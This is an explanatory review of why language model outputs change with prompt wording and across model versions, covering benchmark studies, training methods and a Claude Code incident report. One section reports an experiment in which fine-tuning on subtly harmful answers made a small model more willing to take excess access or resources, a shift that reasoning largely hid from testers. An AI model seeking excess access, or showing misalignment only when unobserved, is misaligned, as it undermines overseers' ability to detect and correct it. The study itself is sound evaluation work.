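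Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. The models were three sizes each of GPT-2 (2019), Pythia and Qwen1.5, and two of Llama 3.2. The largest has 4 billion parameters, and the newest, Llama 3.2, is from 2024. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, switching templates changed the log probability of the right answer by an average of 2.49, equivalent to multiplying or dividing the probability by about 12.

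They also used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in the logits between the template and the question. The template explained more of it in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. But a template can raise or lower the logits of A, B, C and D together and leave their order unchanged. For example, a letter is a much more natural continuation of the templates that end in "Answer:" than of those that stop after the last option without asking for a letter. The result therefore doesn't mean that the template has more influence than the question on which option the model picks. The same caution applies to the factor of 12. A direct test of the margin argument would track the gap between the options' logits.

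Liu and Chu suggest that the underlying problem is that language models move the hidden states of equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two equivalent prompts' hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In an image classifier, by contrast, the vectors for pictures of the same kind moved closer together through most of the layers. The comparison is uneven because they scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of one before measuring distances but apparently didn't scale the language models' hidden states, which usually get longer in later layers.

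In a further experiment, they replaced the hidden state for one prompt with the state for its equivalent partway through the model. The average difference fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three-quarters. This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states, but the result was nearly guaranteed, because copying the final state would make the outputs identical.

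The measurements are more informative about kinds of edit. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms. This matches the *Brittlebench* results for open models, which lost more accuracy from untidy text than from paraphrases. (On whether reordering a template's words matters more than replacing them, Liu and Chu's main text and appendix disagree.)

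### The prompt as evidence about the task

The margin argument doesn't explain why a rewording moves the logits in one direction and not another. One answer is that a model learns from many kinds of document, so it has to infer from the prompt which kind it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, express this as a weighted average over possible tasks. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the average as a sum, which in the notation used here is

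$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} P(a \mid x, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid x), \qquad P(\tau \mid x) \propto P(x \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer and $\tau$ is a task or kind of document. The wording affects the answer through $P(x \mid \tau)$, because some wordings are more common in some kinds of document.

Suppose a question about breaking a mirror could come from a collection of superstitions or from a factual reference work. The answer "seven years of bad luck" has a probability of 95% in the collection and 10% in the reference work. If the wording "What happens if you break a mirror?" makes the collection 60% likely to be the source, the probability of "bad luck" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%. If "What are the effects of breaking a mirror?" makes the collection only 30% likely, the probability is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 35.5%. The more probable answer changes,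 though the model's knowledge of mirrors and superstitions is the same.

Some prompt sensitivity is therefore a reasonable response to an underspecified request. A person asked about the mirror would also have to guess whether the question was about folklore. This ambiguity may partly explain why wording affected results on TruthfulQA more than on any other benchmark in Faghih and colleagues' accessibility study, since many TruthfulQA questions have a popular answer that differs from the true one.

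Solved examples should reduce the ambiguity. If two tasks start out equally likely and each example is twice as likely under the right task as under the other, five examples make the odds 32 to 1 in favour of the right task, a probability of about 97%. Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for an idealised model trained on artificial text. Their proof also had to account for how few-shot prompts differ from ordinary documents. A biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" jumps from a nationality to a new name. The model still finds the right task if each example provides more evidence about the task than these unusual transitions obscure. Small networks trained on the artificial text also showed familiar inconsistencies, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples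 and, in some cases, better results from a zero-shot prompt than a few-shot one.

The proof assumes that the separator between examples is about equally common across tasks, which excludes one of the layout effects that experimenters have found in real models. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), the theory also does not explain how models acquire their set of tasks in training or how they use examples to select the right one. The survey lets almost any useful hidden information count as a task, which makes the theory flexible but hard to refute.

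Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence that can be refuted. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial, where the order of the patients means nothing. A consistent Bayesian reasoner would make the same prediction for patient 51 as for patient 60:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$$

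Inventing data for the patients in between should not change the model's predictions on average, because invented data contain no new information. In experiments on simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings, mainly when they generated long sequences. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian theory requires.

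Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian. Their results rule out correct Bayesian reasoning about unordered data, but not a looser version in which a model weighs possible tasks while treating the order of the examples as meaningful. A model might do this because order matters in most of the text it learns from, but it would still be a mistake when the order is arbitrary.

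Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* that prompts can steer a model toward a particular reading. They gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A neutral prompt asked only for the relation, and three others each emphasised one of the possible answers. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often a model chose the emphasised answer.

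| Model | Implication emphasised | Contradiction emphasised | Uncertainty emphasised | Pairs whose label differed between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +23.8 | +13.4 | +26.6 | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | +8.0 | +16.2 | 24.4% |
| Mistral-7B | −4.6 | +10.4 | +23.6 | 35.0% |

Eight of the nine shifts went in the expected direction. Some improved the model's judgment on one kind of pair but worsened it on another. Emphasising uncertainty raised the share of open pairs that Qwen3-4B labelled correctly from 89.2% to 97.0%, but lowered the share for contradictory pairs from 80.7% to 53.6%.

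These prompts explicitly emphasize different things, so they are not equivalent, and a human annotator's answers might shift a little too. Kim and colleagues leave tests of paraphrases to future work. Their results support task inference as an explanation for the effects of changing emphasis, but do little to explain why replacing a colon with a dash should matter.

### Hidden states that group prompts by format

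If a model understood two prompts as the same request, we might expect it to represent them similarly. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, checked this in small models that play text games. They described each situation in a household game in four formats: plain sections separated by line breaks, the same sections in another order, sections marked with tags, and ordinary prose. They compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

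| Model | Different situations, same format | Same situation, different formats | After training on all four formats | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

(The last two columns also compare the same situation in different formats.)

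The hidden states therefore group prompts by shared words and layout much more than by meaning, but the models still use the meaning. After training on one format, both Flan-T5 models won more than 90% of games in that format, so the tiny differences between the hidden states for different situations must contain enough information to choose the right moves. In other formats, their success rate fell, sometimes by 30 percentage points or more.

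After training on all four formats, the models did about equally well in each format of the household game, but their hidden states for the different formats stayed as far apart as before. Grouping by format is therefore not enough on its own to make performance uneven. Aissi and colleagues then added a *contrastive loss*, a training penalty that pulls descriptions of the same situation together and pushes different situations apart. Compared with training on all four formats, this raised success in a fifth format that the models had never seen from 77% to 92% for the smallest model, from 80% to 86% for the middle one and from 66% to 76% for the largest.

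Sadrieh tried a similar approach on a wider range of tasks. In two small models, a contrastive loss applied at the end of the prompt made the hidden states for different phrasings of the same question much more similar. It did not reduce the variation in results between phrasings, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other. Making hidden states more similar therefore does not reliably make answers more consistent. The two studies' results may differ because Aissi and colleagues tested a new format in a game the models had practised, while Sadrieh tested new tasks.

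### Training on many phrasings

The most direct way to make a model less sensitive to rewording is to train it on several phrasings of each task. For each phrasing, training computes a gradient, which determines whether each parameter should increase or decrease. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the trainable parameters in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings of the same examples gave gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, reduced their size by about a fifth.

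The 57% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a parameter counts as in conflict even if only one phrasing pushes it in the opposite direction from the rest. If five phrasings each pushed parameters up or down at random, about 94% of parameters would be in conflict. The phrasings therefore agreed far more than they would by chance, and their gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Conflicts were most common in the early layers, perhaps because these layers respond more to the surface of the text.

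Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the gradients that point that way. If five phrasings push a parameter by +3, +2, +2, −1 and −1, the ordinary average is +1, but Prompt-TIES averages only the first three and gets +2.33. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops values at random instead of the smallest ones.

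Sadrieh compared this with other training methods on 11 sets of questions from tasks the models had not trained on. One alternative was a *consistency loss*, which penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to different phrasings of the same example. The table gives the average variance of a question's score across phrasings, counting only questions the model solved in at least one phrasing.

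| Training method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing per task | 0.149 | 0.133 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Many phrasings, shuffled | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| All phrasings of an example together | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| The same, with Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Consistency loss | 0.124 | 0.143 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
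| Contrastive loss | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.030 |

Resolving the conflicts nearly halved the variance in the two small models and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It reduced variance much less in the larger models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Shuffled phrasings gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. The consistency loss performed best on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen3-0.6B it did worse than training on one phrasing. On the Llama models, the consistency loss made output probabilities more consistent for familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

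The results also depend on the grading method. These scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. When Sadrieh graded by the probabilities of the options instead, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance only from 0.170 to 0.151 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen3-0.6B. The large advantage of Llama-3.1-8B over Llama-3.2-1B also mostly disappeared. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how consistently the models write their answers. Sadrieh argues, fairly, that written answers are the better test because users see them, but writing answers in a more consistent form is less of an achievement than choosing the same option more consistently.

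### Where the predictions differ

Near-ties between answers explain only part of the sensitivity to wording. If they explained all of it, the questions whose answers change with the wording would also be the ones whose answers change when the same prompt is repeated at a normal temperature. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen-3 8B rarely switched between right and wrong answers when a TruthfulQA question was repeated word for word, but switched much more often when the question was reworded. The model must often have been fairly sure of different answers under different wordings, which requires a large shift in the logits.

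Task inference can explain such shifts, and it predicts that models trained on similar text should respond to a rewording in similar ways. This holds for major rewrites in *The Wording Effect*, where the most harmful kinds of change were largely the same across eight models. It fails for layout. Sclar and colleagues found that the better of two formats for one LLaMA-2 model was also better for another barely more often than by chance. Layout effects seem to depend more on chance differences between the models' parameters. That fits the training account, in which a model learns each phrasing partly separately and nothing forces the results to match.

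The explanations also suggest different remedies. A clearer instruction or a few examples should help if the model has misidentified the task. If the phrasing was rare in its training data, clarifying the request may do nothing, but more varied training should help. Su and colleagues' experiment with separators gave a mixed result, since telling the model which character separated the examples raised average scores but often increased their spread.

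It is uncertain how much of this applies to the leading commercial models. The hidden-state and gradient measurements all come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat them on closed models. The margin argument is arithmetic, so it holds for any model that picks the highest-scoring token. But in a reasoning model, the margin after the prompt affects only the first token of the reasoning, and thousands more tokens may follow before the answer. Lines of reasoning that start differently can still reach the same answer, as they usually do when GPT-5 answers LSAT questions under different prompts.

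Task inference probably carries over to commercial models in a narrower form. Developers train these models to treat a prompt as a user's request, which should leave less doubt about what kind of document it is, but a request can still be ambiguous, however capable the model is. The 57% figure for gradient conflict is the least transferable, because it comes from one way of fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model, and the method based on it worked less well at 8 billion parameters.

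## Comparisons of model versions under fixed and varied prompts

Sending one prompt to an old and a new version of a model measures how much the result changed, but not whether another prompt would have shown the same change. A *crossed design* can answer that, because it runs every prompt on every version. With two versions and two prompts, it gives four scores. If $m_{vp}$ is the score of version $v$ with prompt $p$, the update changes the score by $m_{21}-m_{11}$ under the first prompt and by $m_{22}-m_{12}$ under the second. The interaction is the difference between these two changes:

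$$I = (m_{22}-m_{12}) - (m_{21}-m_{11})$$

If the interaction is zero, the update changed the score by the same amount under both prompts. If it is large, two people using the same model with different prompts could see very different changes. Rearranging the terms gives $(m_{22}-m_{21})-(m_{12}-m_{11})$, so the interaction is also the change in how much the second prompt helps.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

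Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task in the revised version of the paper was to say whether a number is prime. They tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Prompt | March | June | Change in points |
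|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 |
| With the instruction | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| Benefit of the instruction, in points | +24.4 | +0.1 | −24.3 |

Of the 32.9 points that GPT-4 lost with the instruction, 24.3 are the lost benefit of the instruction. GPT-4's responses to it averaged 638 characters in March and four, the length of "[No]", in June. If the questions are independent, that 24.3-point loss has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain it.

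GPT-4's accuracy fell less without the instruction because it started closer to 50%, the score a model gets on this test by always answering "no". In March, GPT-4 scored 9.6 points above that level without the instruction and 34.0 points above it with the instruction. By June, it had lost almost all of both advantages, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that the plain prompt protected against the decline.

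### The dispute over the prime numbers

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, used only the step-by-step prompt for this task and tested only primes, so it did not compare the model versions across different prompts. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Some users took the GPT-4 result as proof of what they had already suspected, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* (2023), and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might have got worse even though most of its measures had improved.

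The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that "yes" was the right answer to every question. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and mostly guessed, and that only the usual guess had changed.

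They confirmed that the June version of GPT-4 ignored the request for steps, but argued that this made little difference because the March version mostly listed steps without carrying them out. In one response, the March version listed the 33 odd primes up to 139 as possible factors of 19,997 and stated that none of them divided it, without doing any division. One response is weak evidence, however, and when Chen and colleagues sent the same question to the March version again, it wrote out the result of all 33 divisions.

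The two teams also chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not find the answer from the last digit. For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000. Only about 5% of the composites in that range have no factor below 30, and more than half are even. If the March version of GPT-4 was still right on 97.6% of the primes, its overall score of 84.0% means it was right on about 70% of these easier composites.

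Checking only the last digit would have scored almost the same. About 67% of the composites in this range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would average about 84% on the revised test and get every one of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes 84% poor evidence of real prime testing. In another March response, GPT-4 divided 4,323 by 3, got 1,441 "with a remainder", and concluded that 4,323 was prime, although the division is exact.

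On this task, the critics were right that the first version of the paper gave no evidence that the model had lost an ability, but they dismissed the missing steps too quickly. Those steps had added 24 points on ordinary numbers.

The results on a second task in the revised paper are harder to explain by guessing. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly summing the squares of its digits, as with 19 (82, 68, 100, 1).

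| Model and prompt | March | June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 |
| GPT-4, with the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% | −48.4 |
| GPT-3.5, without the instruction | 32.2% | 27.6% | −4.6 |
| GPT-3.5, with the instruction | 30.6% | 48.2% | +17.6 |

In June, GPT-4 usually answered that the range contained one happy number. A fixed guess is unlikely to have produced its 83.6% accuracy in March, so the written steps must have helped. On this task, even the direction of the change depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got slightly better when asked only for the answer and much worse when asked for steps, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse.

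### Code, capital letters and other matters of form

Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against a set of tests, and told them to write only the code. The table gives the share of responses that LeetCode accepted.

| Model | As written, March | As written, June | Extra text removed, March | Extra text removed, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
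| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

The June versions put formatting marks around the code. Chat products use these marks to display code neatly, but LeetCode can't run code that contains them. The first version of the paper reported scores only for the code as written, marks included, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this penalised GPT-4 for trying to be helpful. They also wrote that the researchers had not evaluated the code's correctness. This was not quite fair, since LeetCode does run tests, but the marks made correct programs fail along with wrong ones.

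With the extra text removed, the number of problems GPT-4 solved rose from 26 in March to 35 in June, a difference that could be due to chance. The apparent collapse was therefore a change of format. It was still a real change in behaviour, because the prompt had asked for code alone, and any product that ran the output directly would have stopped working.

In a test of whether GPT-4 could put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, its success rate dropped even more, from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which seems to have caused the drop.

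The June version of GPT-4 worked better with some existing prompts than the March version did. Chen and colleagues tested both on a question-answering program from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The program's prompt required each response to follow a set format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, at least partly because the March version often found the right answer but didn't follow the format, so the program couldn't read it.

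### When an unchanged prompt stops working

Since an unchanged prompt can't cause a decline by itself, calling the decline a product of prompt design can only mean that it depends on the prompt, so that someone who had phrased the request differently would have seen little or none of it. A crossed design can test this by comparing the versions under the prompt that suits each of them best:

$$\Delta^{*} = \max_p m_{2p} - \max_p m_{1p}$$

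If the old prompt's score has dropped but $\Delta^{*}$ is close to zero, the new version can still do the task, but the old prompt no longer suits it. If $\Delta^{*}$ is as large as the drop, switching to another of the tested prompts would not have helped.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, used four prompts to test how five models from the GPT-3.5 family labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The table covers the update from the March 2023 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo to the June one. Developers who used the model's general name received this update without notice.

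| Prompt | March | June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction before the comment | 76.7% | 67.1% | −9.6 |
| Short instruction after the comment | 74.3% | 74.5% | +0.2 |
| Description of toxic comments, then the instruction | 91.5% | 92.8% | +1.3 |
| Short instruction and two solved examples | 73.3% | 77.4% | +4.1 |

(The paper's text gives the last change as 5.1 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

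A developer using the first prompt lost almost ten points, but $\Delta^{*}$ is +1.3, so that loss was a product of prompt design in the sense above. For GPT-4 on prime numbers, $\Delta^{*}$ is −32.9, the same as the drop under the step-by-step prompt, so neither prompt would have avoided it. A third prompt might have, perhaps one that required the model to show each division, but $\Delta^{*}$ can cover only the prompts that somebody has tried.

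The loss in the first row may also be a poor measure of how well the model recognises toxic comments. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, more than any model did with any prompt. Most of the errors must therefore have been false alarms, and the update probably made the model more likely to call a comment toxic under that one prompt. As with the primes, the set of questions was lopsided, so a shift in the model's usual answer looked like a large change in skill.

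Mixed effects like these were common. Ma and colleagues treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update and used a second set of texts, discussions from the programming site GitHub. In 55% of cases, the update helped some prompts and hurt others. The effects of the March-to-June update differed between the two sets. On the GitHub discussions, it raised the first prompt's score by 1.2 points and lowered the score of the prompt with examples by 4.0 points, although with only 174 discussions both changes could be due to chance.

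The updates also changed answers that the models had seemed certain of. Ma and colleagues estimated certainty by repeating each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of the cases where an update turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had given the same label all 20 times.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio tests its prompts on each new model version, rewrites those that fail and repeats the tests until all of them pass. The first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

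Paraphrasing the prompt can sometimes repair part of the damage caused by a version change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research. They ran fixed copies of the weights themselves, so no provider could alter the models during the test. With an unchanged prompt, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It no longer turned its assessments into useful scores, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal and the number of defects it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones.

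Paraphrasing the prompt raised the standard deviation of the new version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 but left the scores of version 3.1 unchanged. Rewording therefore explains some of the difference between the versions, but not most of it, because the new version's scores were still at least 42% less spread out than the old version's.

### A version gap that survives changes of prompt

The strongest evidence against attributing inconsistency to prompts comes from *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), an audit of AI peer reviews. Guo asked 20 models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, before the conference had decided on them. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as acceptance. On a sample of 24 papers, with a few exclusions, Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) accepted 82% and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) accepted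 12%. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of the same papers.

The original prompt included a sentence reminding the model that most submissions are not accepted. Guo tried removing this sentence or replacing it with an acceptance rate of 30%. Guo also tried replacing the long system prompt of Claude Code, the program that ran the models, with one line. The gaps in the table are calculated only from papers that both versions reviewed, so they can differ slightly from the difference between the columns.

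| Prompt | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| Reminder removed | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| Acceptance rate of 30% stated | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 |

Changing the prompt never moved either version's acceptance rate by more than 25 percentage points, while the two versions always differed by at least 43. The gap was similar in Google's models. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 79% of the papers and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 8%, and they still differed by 63 points when the reminder was removed.

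Resampling noise can't explain gaps of this size. When Guo ran the same version twice on the same papers, between one and five papers switched between rejection and acceptance. Between the two Opus versions, 15 papers moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. In a larger test with a preregistered analysis, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%, and again no paper moved from rejection to acceptance.

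The shorter system prompt still removed more than a third of the original gap between the models, because it lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate by 25 points and left all of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged. Two people who used the same models through different products could therefore disagree about how much stricter the new version was, even though both would find it stricter.

Guo then looked for the stage of reviewing where the versions diverged. After deleting all scores and recommendations from the reviews, Guo had each version rate the remaining critiques without seeing the papers. This design is also crossed, but it varies the author of the critique instead of the prompt. The table gives the acceptance rates for 22 papers.

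| Author of the critique | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 36% | 64% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Switching to the newer version's critiques lowered the acceptance rate by 36 points with one rater and 57 with the other, or about 47 on average. Switching to the newer rater raised it by about 17. The remaining 39 points of the drop come from the step between critique and verdict. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the papers in its full reviews but only 36% based on its own critiques, while Opus 5.5 accepted 14% and 7%. On a larger set of 79 papers, the change in critiques lowered the rate by 35 points, the change in rater raised it by 14, and the step between critique and verdict lowered it by 30.

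Opus 5.5 therefore did more than apply a stricter cut-off to the same assessment. After another model had put the critiques into a neutral format, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so by its reading the extra criticisms were mostly real. The finding about the raters is less secure, because Opus 5.5 was the harsher rater by 14 points when the raters could also see the paper.

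Guo tested only three changes of prompt, all of which kept the same review form and four-point scale. Guo did not show the models papers with human ratings as examples. Such examples might have taught both versions what standard to apply. The gap also varied with the papers. It was 44 points on a second batch of 57 submissions and 14 on a small set of papers from the previous year.

The two versions agreed more when their answers were used to rank the papers. Guo also asked each version to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions, and on the second batch the two versions' estimates had a correlation of 0.73. If each version accepted the top 30% by its own estimates, the two would agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their ratings. Chance alone would produce about 32 agreements under the 30% rule. Much of the gap was therefore a shift in the scale, which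 a conference could correct by setting a new cut-off for each version. Rewording the request to be stricter or more lenient did not bring the versions closer together.

Zhang and Yang found that, with the prompt unchanged, Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 scored them more strictly than GPT-5.4.

### Comparing a model with itself

Every comparison of versions needs a measure of how much the results differ when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues measured this for one task, a survey of opinions. GPT-3.5's June version answered 27% of the questions differently from its March version. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Most of the 27% was therefore a real change between versions.

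*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this check a standard part of its method and calls it a null test. Every model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different versions. Across 40 models and settings, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two sets. The differences went in both directions, so they averaged only 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. A reported drift of two or three points in a test of this size would therefore be weak evidence of a real change.

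Kaplan then deliberately changed a model, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of it on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some of them subtly harmful, and compared them with a copy trained only on correct answers. The test questions were unrelated to medicine and asked, for example, whether the model would take more access or resources than its task needed. Each question came in six paraphrases. The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points.

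| Share of harmful training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The Qwen copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on, but gave acceptable answers far less often with reasoning off. GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern on happy numbers, where the decline appeared only when the prompt asked for reasoning. Qwen's reasoning switch changes the template around the user's question, so it also changes the text the model receives, although the user sees the same question.

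A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment, without reasoning, the 75% copy scored 20.9 points below the comparison copy, and with at most 256 tokens of reasoning it scored 4.7 points below. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, though Kaplan is less sure of that result. Reasoning may hide the change because the training answers contained none, so they mainly changed how the model responds when it answers directly. Reasoning also pushed every copy close to a perfect score, which left less room for differences, but that can't account for 30 points.

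Harmful examples had a much weaker effect in the prompt than in the training data. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt of the original model, with reasoning on. The model's share of acceptable answers stayed within one point of its result with 100 correct exchanges, whereas fine-tuning on harmful answers alone had lowered the share by 12 points. However, fine-tuning used far more examples, 6,000 in total. With the harmful exchanges in its prompt, the model also reached its token limit before answering 55 of 790 questions, compared with none when the exchanges were correct.

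These results suggest that users may blame the wrong update. If one update changes a model's weights and a later one shortens its default reasoning, the effect of the first may become visible only after the second. A user who kept the same prompt throughout would date the decline to the later update. Kaplan tested only two small open models, with changes made deliberately and not by a provider, so it is unclear how often this happens in commercial products.

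## Incident reports and monitoring of deployed services

When many users complain at once that a model has got worse, few of them have the saved prompts and repeated runs that a controlled comparison needs. The company that runs the service can do more, because it knows what it changed and when. In the best-documented recent case, two of the three causes were changes to parts of the prompt that users had not written.

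### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began reporting worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes them to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Setting |
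| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from the conversation | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Prompt content |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Prompt wording |

Anthropic said the problems did not affect the API or the inference layer, the system that runs the model. A developer who sent prompts directly to the API should therefore have seen no decline.

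Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because the models sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had found medium effort slightly less capable but much faster. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

The bug came from an attempt to speed up old sessions. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in each new request, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The model could then lose its reason for leaving a file alone, such as another program relying on that file. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive.

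The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Neither change to the prompt is an example of prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. The bug removed information and the length limits added a requirement, so different responses were to be expected. The length limits can also explain little of the episode, because they were in force for only four of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, and the first complaints came about six weeks before they were introduced.

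### Why the tests missed the problems

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that Anthropic's tests caught none of the three problems. That isn't quite right about the first, because the tests found a small loss of capability at medium effort. Anthropic accepted the loss in exchange for speed and misjudged how much users would mind.

The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition automated tests can easily omit. It got past code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

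Several weeks of testing showed no harm from the length limits, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations. A drop that small is also hard to distinguish from chance. If a model solves about 70% of 500 tasks in each of two independent runs, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 2.9 points. Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the error, but a tester may still need several repeats to detect a three-point drop.

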